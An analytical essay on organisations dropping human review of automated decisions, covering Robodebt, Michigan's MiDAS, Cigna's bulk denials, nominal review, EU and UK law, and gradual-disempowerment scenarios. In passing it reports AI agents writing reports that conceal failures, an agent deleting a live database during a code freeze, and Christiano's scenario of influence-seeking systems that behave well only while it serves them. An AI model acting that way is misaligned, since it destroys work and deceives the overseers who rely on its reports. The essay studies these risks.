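Australians on income support report their earnings to the government every fortnight. From 2004, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with employers' figures from the tax office. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, and could require employers to provide pay records. The department did not investigate the rest because doing so cost too much.

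In early 2015 the department proposed pursuing every discrepancy since the 2010–11 financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the department demanded repayment.

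Suppose a student earns $13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. The robodebt system averages her income over the year, treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight she claimed, and bills her for benefits she was entitled to. An expert witness to the later royal commission wrote in The Conversation (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*) that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

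The system could limit the averaging to the months someone had worked, but only if the tax records had the right dates. One woman in Glenn's report left her job in November 2010, but the records showed her working there all year. The system charged her $5,874.53, which the department later reduced to zero.

Much of the saving came from shifting the officers' work onto recipients, who now had to enter their own income. The department stopped asking employers for records, so people had to find payslips up to six years old, sometimes from businesses that had closed. The department planned 783,000 cases for 2016–17, about 39 times as many as its officers had investigated in a year.

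Before automating the method, the department had officers apply it by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, starting in July 2015. Everyone who replied in that phase spoke to an officer, and the cases were more likely to involve real debts than those that followed, so good results were weak evidence about the automated system.

Cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme in March 2015. The royal commission found that the proposal mentioned neither averaging nor advice that averaging was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department's staff while they were preparing the proposal.

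*Accountability and justice*, a report calling for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The department told Glenn it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. About 20% of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing, much as under the manual system, but that figure leaves out everyone who couldn't find their payslips or never saw the letter. For six of the complainants Glenn describes, reassessment cut their total debt by 92%, from $20,597 to $1,717. These cases came from complaints, so they can't show the overall error rate.

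Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. By the end of 2016 critics were publicly attacking the scheme's accuracy, and the department paused it in January 2017. Glenn then investigated and concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme resumed and ran until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

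Meanwhile, people took out loans and drew on retirement savings to repay the debts, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. One casual worker told the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and had had suicidal thoughts. The department later reduced her debt from $4,386.09 to $507.55. The government eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised refunds. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement with victims at $1.2 billion.

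### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old computer system. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that the agency wanted to cut more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that it did dismiss a third of its workers, among them almost everyone who investigated fraud.

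*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS determined fraud. When a claim didn't match the wages an employer had reported, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, the system recorded intentional fraud, though it had no means of judging intent. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

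The agency then demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she didn't answer it. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

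A consulting firm had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and an examiner review them, but the agency automated the decisions instead. The firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. That reluctance may have protected people from wrongful findings.

The often-quoted figure that 93% of the findings were wrong comes from a partial review in 2016, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports. The complete review appears in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers findings that claimants had not appealed:

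| Who made the finding | Cases | Share the agency reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as intentional fraud, and the fraud finding triggered the penalty.

Cases that went to an investigator were reversed 44% of the time, which is still very high. That was about half the rate for other cases, though the two groups may have involved different kinds of cases. Staff used the same decision rules as the computer, and a reviewer who must treat silence as fraud can't catch errors that the rule itself causes. The system always produced the same finding from the same answers, but this consistency was worth little because the rule was wrong.

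A very small audit would have exposed the problem if the auditor had contacted claimants instead of reapplying the rules. If 85% of the findings were wrong, a random sample of three would include at least one wrong finding 99.7% of the time.

Without such audits, the agency depended on appeals to reveal its errors. Appeals resolved only 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total. Many people learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal had passed, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered, according to Gilman. Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the appeals that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). If judges rejected 92% of the 4,955, they caught about 4,600 wrong findings, fewer than one in ten, and left about 44,000 for the later review.

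Those few appeals were still a clear warning. According to a later opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one of the agency's lawyers said that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. The director said she switched off automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Gilman instead credits pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. Both could be true, since staff warnings may have carried more weight once outsiders were watching.

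The agency refunded $20.8 million, and Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings. An appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not personally liable, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

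### Why removal looked worthwhile from inside

The break-even error rate depends on what an error costs the organization, and these agencies bore very little of the damage. Suppose an officer's investigation costs $100 and stops 80% of wrong debts (both numbers are invented). People who paid Robodebt demands paid an average of about $2,000 each. If the department had lost $2,000 on every wrong debt, investigating would have saved it money whenever more than 6.25% of debts were wrong.

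But the department lost nothing when someone paid a debt they didn't owe, unless that person challenged it. If 5% of people did, and each challenge cost $100 to resolve, the average wrong debt would cost the department $5. The break-even error rate would be 2,500%, so checking would have cost more than it saved even if every debt had been wrong. A 10% chance of having to refund everyone would add $200 to the average loss and lower the break-even rate to about 61%, so an agency that cared only about its own budget could still have accepted errors in more than half its debts.

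In Michigan, wrong findings brought in money. The agency's income from penalties and interest rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year, according to Charette, and the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. A check that mainly reduced this income could not have paid for itself. This doesn't prove that officials kept the system for the money, but nothing in the agency's accounts would have prompted them to stop using it.

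Timing also favoured removing people, because the savings on staff appeared in the first budget, while the refunds and settlements came years later, often under different managers or ministers.

Officials' beliefs about recipients mattered too. Gilman describes a similar scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority adopted an automated system in 2013 to find fraud in childcare benefits. The system led to false accusations against thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A parliamentary investigation criticized officials for assuming that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. An official who believed that would expect only one accusation in five to be wrong and would see much less reason to check.

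Most of the people Robodebt pursued had discrepancies that no officer would have checked under the old system. The department could therefore see Robodebt as extra coverage, but the people who received false debts would have been better off without it.

The agencies thought their systems were reliable, which is one defence of the idea that reliability determines when organizations remove people. Michigan's director said that, apart from occasional hiccups, MiDAS did what the agency had expected. In a sense it did, because it applied its rules faithfully. But an organization that has not measured its system's error rate can be confident in the system even if it makes many errors. If the idea means only that organizations remove people once they feel confident in a system, it offers no threshold for predicting when they will.

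### Reversals and their causes

When an organization brings people back, it is tempting to conclude that the system made too many errors. The causes are often mixed:

| Case | What led to the reversal | Role of errors |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, 2015 | Staff warnings, federal pressure, a lawsuit and press coverage | Large, as most automatic fraud findings were wrong |
| Robodebt, 2017 | Public criticism | Indirect, since averaging continued |
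| Robodebt, 2019 | Legal advice and a court ruling | Indirect, as the rule was unlawful as well as inaccurate |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | A regulator's ban after cars entered closed lanes | One recurring failure, despite a low overall crash rate |
| Aurora's trucks, 2025 | A request from the truck's manufacturer | None reported |

The 2017 changes to Robodebt restored some human help without fixing the main fault, which was that people who didn't respond could receive a debt based on averaged income. The department sent letters by registered post, tried to phone people who hadn't finished the online process and referred more complex cases to staff. It also stopped automatically applying a 10% recovery fee to people who responded. These changes probably prevented some wrong debts, because more people learned that they could correct their income information.

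Companies may also bring people back because they have more cases to handle. Suppose an insurer's system settles 90% of 10,000 monthly claims alone and passes the other 1,000 to ten handlers. If storms raise the number of claims to 15,000, the insurer needs 15 handlers, although the system is as reliable as before. A newspaper might report that the insurer had rehired staff after its AI failed. To rule out a rise in cases as the cause, one would need three figures from before and after the reversal, which companies seldom publish in full: the number of cases, the share the system passed to people and the error rate on the rest.

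Predictions that companies will regret cutting staff often lack error rates. *The companies cutting humans for AI*, by Triscritti and Kurtzig, argues that firms removing people only to save money will regret it. Its examples include an AI agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, and a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail after facial recognition wrongly linked her to crimes in North Dakota. Both incidents did serious damage, the second to someone outside the organization. But two incidents don't establish an error rate, and the article doesn't show that either organization brought people back as a result. Triscritti and Kurtzig also run companies that build AI products, and they recommend keeping people in such systems.

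### Why scandals can't show how often this happens

Failures like Robodebt and MiDAS reach the press far more often than removals that cause no trouble. Suppose 1,000 organizations drop a human check and 50 of them do it too early. If the press reports 60% of the failures and 1% of the successes, readers hear about 30 failures and roughly ten successes. About three-quarters of the cases they know about are failures, compared with 5% of all cases. Gilman also points to failures of welfare algorithms in Denmark, France, Spain and India. These cases are good evidence that the problem extends beyond two governments, but a list of failures leaves out agencies whose systems worked.

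Private firms are probably under-represented as well, because a company that quietly rehires its reviewers faces nothing comparable to the Australian royal commission. The commission received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Some failures also go unreported because nobody is harmed enough to complain. Charette cites an automated system for rating US veterans' disabilities that awarded significantly higher benefits than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. Veterans who received too much had little reason to appeal, so a lawsuit like the one that exposed MiDAS was unlikely to expose these errors.

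## Human review that continues on paper only

Staff overrode only 2% of the automated ratings of US veterans' disabilities. They may have found almost nothing wrong, or they may hardly have looked. If they hardly looked, this was *nominal review*, a check that remains in the procedure but no longer stops errors. An organization with nominal review still appears to have a person in its workflow, so surveys that count human checks may overstate how many people actually check a machine's work.

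### Five tests an outsider could apply

A regulator or journalist can start by checking how long reviewers spend on each case. If comparing a vet invoice with the policy takes two minutes and a claims handler spends four seconds, the handler has not compared them. A long average time is weaker evidence of real review, because a handler may spend ten minutes on each of a few hard claims and approve the rest unread.

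The *override rate*, the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers change, is easy to collect but proves nothing by itself. If reviewers never change a correct decision, the override rate equals the system's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. Very different claims desks can therefore report the same figure:

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions that take effect |
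|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 10% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 1% | 0.4% | 39.6% |

A high override rate isn't proof of good review either, since reviewers may be changing correct decisions.

Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. By the rule of three, if reviewers stop none of 60 planted errors, their catch rate is probably below 5%. A person should be able to notice each error in the file but not in the machine's summary. At the pet insurer, for example, a test claim could have a plausible summary but an attached invoice for someone else's dog.

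Reviewers also need access to the evidence. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case study. Operators there had to infer the amount of cooling water in the reactor from an auxiliary tank. The tank stayed full while the reactor lost its water, so they thought the reactor had too much and shut off the emergency pumps. A person who reads only an AI agent's report is in a similar position. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can misstate what their tools returned and write reports that conceal failures.

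Finally, reviewers need the *power to refuse*. Debby Day, a doctor who spent nearly 15 years reviewing cases for the American health insurer Cigna, found the wrong name, body part or disease in files that the company's nurses had prepared. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Without Day's correction, the request would almost certainly have been denied. She says in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) that her bosses didn't want to hear about such mistakes, put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. This is one former employee's account, but a reviewer whose employer measures speed has a reason not to look for errors.

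Reviewers can't stop many errors if they lack time, evidence or the power to refuse, and they may still miss most errors even when they have all three. The only way to show that a review works is therefore to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require an insurer's own doctors, called medical directors, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The claims had gone through a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. Cigna pays if the diagnosis is on the list. Otherwise, a medical director signs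 the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took the doctors about 100 hours in total. Even if that average is wrong, the totals for individual doctors left little time for review. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

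One of the patients, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

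Cost explains why nobody opened the files. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. It was therefore cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims without checking them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change saved money only if nobody did one. Cigna added the test. It also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it would learn of few mistakes.

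Cigna rejects this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller reply, Cigna says there are about 50 of these procedures and that it pays 94% of the claims automatically. It says denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims and come after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code or appeal, and most patients owe nothing extra because providers in Cigna's network shouldn't bill them. Cigna adds that the savings go to employers and other clients, and that the software only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence.

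These are good reasons to think that a wrong denial usually does limited damage, but they don't show that the doctors read anything. If Cigna denied the other 6% of claims, 300,000 denials would imply about five million claims in two months. Paying the other 4.7 million correctly wouldn't show whether the 300,000 denials were right. Cigna states that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviews them.

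On paper, PxDx resembles the pet insurers' process of paying claims automatically and sending refusals to human reviewers. An outsider can't tell from this description whether the reviewers read the claims.

### What the court decided

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case proceed. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did this by using the PxDx algorithm. The judge held that the promise could not mean an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

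California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients alleged that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, and the judge found that doctors working that fast could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna won on other points. Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that the system had not processed their cases, and they offered no evidence that it had. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, but allowed them to try again.

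At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors failed to review the claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the patients ask on 29 October to sue on behalf of a wider class. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

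### Michigan's investigators

Review can also fail when reviewers are not in a hurry. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 44% of the MiDAS fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. Investigators had to follow the computer's rules, so if a claimant never answered the questionnaire, an investigator would have had to find fraud even after spending an hour on the case.

Checking how long these investigators spent on each case might not have revealed that they lacked the power to refuse. A planted case in which the claimant had never seen the questionnaire would have exposed the problem immediately. The human involvement that Michigan law now requires will help only if staff are allowed to depart from a bad rule.

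### Why organizations keep reviewers who don't review

Reviewers who stop no errors add no value in the break-even calculation, however many errors the system makes, so an organization that keeps them must have another reason.

One reason organizations keep nominal reviewers is that the law or a contract requires a person, and a nominal reviewer is a cheap way to appear to comply. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 denials would cost $15,000. Spending five minutes on each file would take 25,000 hours and cost $3.75 million. Cigna's legal department approved PxDx, according to a former official, and Cigna's lawyers later argued in court that its doctors made the decisions.

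Liability is another reason organizations keep a nominal reviewer. If a person signed each decision, the organization can present a wrong one as that person's misjudgment instead of a fault in the system. The signature also reassures customers and legislators, who may not ask how long the person spent reviewing each decision.

The reviewer can also take the blame. Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and manage it. News reports about Three Mile Island concentrated on operator error, although managers had ignored repeated filter problems and nothing in the control room showed that a valve was in the wrong position. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian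 in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Elish's cases are good evidence that blame can fall on people who had little control, but weak evidence that organizations keep people in order to shift blame onto them. She notes that this shift can happen by accident. At Cigna, blame has not shifted this way so far. Journalists named individual doctors who had signed denials, but the patients sued the company.

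### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This tempts organizations to add a nominal reviewer to avoid the rule, but a purely formal check doesn't exempt a decision.

The EU Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the lender's decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that supplies scores may have to comply with Article 22 even though its customers' staff formally decide. Courts have to judge how much the score influenced those staff. An override rate can't settle that, because a lender that follows 99% of scores may simply agree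 with them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override or reverse it. This covers access to evidence and the power to refuse, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

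Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that many AI agents may not count as high-risk, and they think the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

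Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, narrows the restriction on fully automated decisions mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organizations must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them contest the result and provide a person to intervene if they ask. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so adding a nominal reviewer shouldn't change its legal status.

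A British insurer now has less reason than a German one to keep a nominal reviewer. If British firms drop reviewers after the change in the law while their systems' error rates stay the same, that will be good evidence that the old law had kept those reviewers in place.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted that, under the state's rule on medical denials, Californians can no longer choose a cheaper health plan that lets software decide what is medically necessary.

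### Rules that ask for more than people can do

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and guidelines. Some restrict decisions made by machines alone. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and he concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

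The experiments on reviewers mostly support him. They also show that catch rates vary widely, so requiring human review can reduce errors in some settings.

Green also argues that these policies make matters worse, because a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to junior staff. This is harder to establish, since it depends on whether agencies would have used the same systems without a reviewer. Australia's Robodebt scheme and MiDAS both removed people from many decisions, so some agencies will use such systems without one.

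He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show evidence that any human oversight would work, then wait for public review and approval. Michigan's agency would have had to show that its investigators could recognize a false accusation. The proposal is for governments, so an insurer would need a regulator to fill the same role.

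### Removal in all but name, or a safeguard worth keeping

When review is only nominal, an organization can in effect remove people from a workflow without anyone deciding to. An insurer that plans to dismiss its claims handlers has a reason to ask how many errors it can accept, but nobody has to ask if the handlers gradually stop reading claims. According to ProPublica, Cigna's presentation on the nerve test estimated the number of extra denials and the savings, and warned of "a negative customer experience". The published account includes no estimate of how many denials would be wrong.

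The argument for keeping a nominal reviewer is that it preserves a right of appeal, a record of who decided and a way to bring real review back. The Cigna lawsuit supports this. The patients' surviving claims rest on the plans' promise that a doctor would decide and on a state law that required it. If the plans had openly let software decide, and the law had allowed it, the patients could not have sued on those grounds. Cigna also still employs doctors who could read the files, whereas Michigan laid off nearly its entire fraud investigation unit.

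But most of these benefits don't depend on a nominal reviewer. An insurer can let people appeal a machine's refusal to a person, as British law now requires for significant decisions. A log of what the software did is a better record than a signature implying that a doctor decided. Real review would also be hard to restore at Cigna's scale, and doctors who only sign denials get no practice in judging claims. The right to sue over a broken promise is harder to replace.

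An organization effectively removes humans from a workflow when its reviewers lose the ability to catch errors, which may be years before it changes its procedure. If this happens, the official date makes the organization appear to have kept human review for longer than it did.

### Repairs

Frequent planted targets with feedback have the best support among the methods experimenters have tried for raising catch rates. But the participants were trying to find errors, and none faced a monthly scorecard like the one that tracks how quickly Cigna's doctors clear PxDx cases. The results therefore don't show whether planted errors would help where managers reward speed.

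Mitchell and colleagues also propose training overseers to recognize the signs of fatigue. Like their other proposals, this one draws on research into other kinds of automation, and they do not test it on people who oversee AI agents.

An insurer could also have its reviewers check a random sample of denials. In the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent signing 300,000 denials, they could have read 1,200 randomly chosen files for five minutes each. If they had found no wrong denials, Cigna could have been 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate was below 0.25%. If they had found 120, Cigna would have known that about one denial in ten was wrong. This assumes that five minutes is enough to judge a file, which may be optimistic if the doctor first has to request the patient's records.

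A law that requires a doctor to decide every denial can lead an insurer to have doctors sign 300,000 denials instead of carefully reading a sample of 1,200, because reading a sample would not satisfy the law. A regulator could require the sample and publish the error rate, but if it dropped the doctor requirement in exchange, patients would lose one of the legal grounds on which they sued Cigna.

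## What scenarios of gradual human disempowerment assume about reliability

Cigna's doctors kept signing denials that some of them said they had not read. Some AI researchers expect something similar to happen to whole institutions, with people formally in charge of firms and governments that no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument, describing a slow loss of human influence rather than a sudden seizure of power by AI.

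These scenarios first assume that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, organizations will need people less. Organizations that keep people anyway will then lose out to competitors, and human influence over institutions will fade, perhaps permanently.

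Two earlier essays contain parts of this argument. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing actual crime. In his scenario, people correct the measures until the system becomes too complex for them to follow. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of companies whose software makes their management decisions. These companies outpace the rest and increasingly trade with each other, until even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. In one version managers lose their jobs first and in another engineers do, but the outcome is the same because competition drives both.

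### Three meanings of "good enough"

These scenarios describe the AI as competitive or profitable without giving an error rate. How reliable it has to be depends on why an organization would prefer it to people.

At the pet insurer's claims desk, a handler working alone costs $10 per claim and gets 2% of claims wrong, and each error costs $500. Suppose the system costs almost nothing to run, and its error rate starts at 32% and halves every year (all these numbers are invented). An insurer that waits until the system is as accurate as its handlers will replace them when its error rate reaches 2%. An insurer that compares costs will replace them at 4%, because the $10 saved on each claim covers the cost of the extra errors.

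If nine in ten errors are caught and cost $20 each to fix, the average error costs $68. A handler then costs $11.36 per claim, including errors, and the system is cheaper if its error rate is below 17%. If errors go undetected and customers bear nine-tenths of the damage, a handler costs the insurer $11 per claim, and the system is cheaper if its error rate is below 22%.

| What makes the system good enough | Error rate at which handlers go | When | Main harm |
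|---|---|---|---|
| It is as accurate as people | 2% | After four years | People lose influence although the work goes well |
| Its errors are cheap to repair | 17% | After about a year | Rare failures that nobody can repair |
| Its errors cost the insurer little | 22% | After about half a year | Wrong decisions that customers pay for |

Kulveit and colleagues mostly expect AI to make better and faster decisions than people. Each system may do what its owner asks while the economy grows. In the milder outcome, which they call *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but lose their share of economic influence. Error rates would not reveal this, so they propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

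This version requires AI to be reliable in almost every kind of work, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. But people may also become less reliable. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make unnecessary. If the insurer stopped training handlers and their error rate rose from 2% to 4%, the system would match them a year earlier without improving any faster.

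In the second case, described by Christiano, repairs work at first, so people come to rely on systems with known faults. He points out that if people fix small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Then many automated systems fail together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also fears that training could produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. A long error-free record would then be poor evidence of how they would behave later.

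The third case needs the least reliable AI and could happen first. It is also the best documented, because Australia and Michigan removed people from benefit decisions while error rates were high. In the example, customers lose an average of $9 per claim to errors while people do the work and $99 when the insurer switches at 22%. But victims can complain and sue, and both governments eventually stopped. Hidden errors therefore explain early removal well but permanent disempowerment less well. In Critch's story, victims have no such remedy because the companies supply cheap goods and the courts judge harm by whether consumers are better off.

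People could also lose influence without leaving the workflow. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from what people want. This could happen even if the AI system were not reliable enough to run unattended, because the person on the team could still correct its ordinary mistakes.

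### Two competing insurers

Whether competition punishes human oversight, as these scenarios assume, depends on who pays for errors. Suppose two insurers use the same system, which gets 1% of claims wrong, at a total cost of $500 per error. Each insurer pays $2 per claim for a handler who catches 80% of the errors.

| Cost to an insurer per claim | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, insurer bears the full $500 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
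| 1% error rate, insurer bears $50 | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| 0.2% error rate, insurer bears the full $500 | $2.20 | $1.00 |

In the first row, an insurer that drops review raises its own costs and its competitor can undercut it, so competition protects the handlers' jobs.

In the second row, customers bear $450 of each error. Suppose both insurers charge $3.10 per claim and earn $1. The first drops review, cuts its price to $1.60 and earns $1.10. If the second matches that price and keeps its handlers, it loses 50 cents on every claim, so it must drop review too or lose its customers. Once both drop review, customers pay $1.50 less per claim but lose $3.60 more to uncorrected errors. The example works only if customers can't see the errors, because otherwise they would have stayed with the insurer that kept its handlers.

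In the third row, the system is reliable enough that review costs more than it saves, so both insurers drop it and nobody is worse off.

So competition can remove reviewers because the system is good or because its errors harm someone else, and an outsider who sees only the price cut can't tell which. Catalini and colleagues, who think competitive markets under-price verification, argue that the economy could settle into an "Augmented Economy" if the capacity to verify keeps up with AI's capabilities, or a "Hollow Economy" if it doesn't. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, which leaves out errors, competition between just two firms produces excessive automation once AI costs almost nothing.

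The pressure also depends on how much of the price goes on review. The second row's saving of $1.60 is less than 1% of a $240 claim, and few customers would switch insurers to save that much. But if AI writes a report for $1 and a person spends $50 worth of time checking it, dropping the check cuts the cost by 98%. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that strict oversight could make a firm uncompetitive is therefore much more plausible for reports and software than for paying vet bills.

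### The view that errors slow delegation down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI can learn a game like chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of real-world learning had to be safe. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical models. They think market forces will keep people in control because badly controlled AI is "too error prone to make business sense", and that a system would have to work reliably on minor decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones.

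In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that requiring a person to approve every action rarely lasts, because the person starts approving without checking or the organization loses to a less careful competitor. But they think people can keep control without such approval by auditing systems, monitoring them, limiting their access and building in automatic stops, and they expect a growing share of jobs to consist of this work. For example, an insurer that replaced its claims handlers with a good sample audit would no longer check each claim but would still control its error rate.

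They argue that competing firms race to cut safety when they can push the costs onto others, and stop when regulation makes them bear those costs. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and led the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and failed. Social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. By that reasoning, wrongful insurance refusals are closer to social media harms than to car crashes, because when a customer never appeals, there is no sign that anything went wrong.

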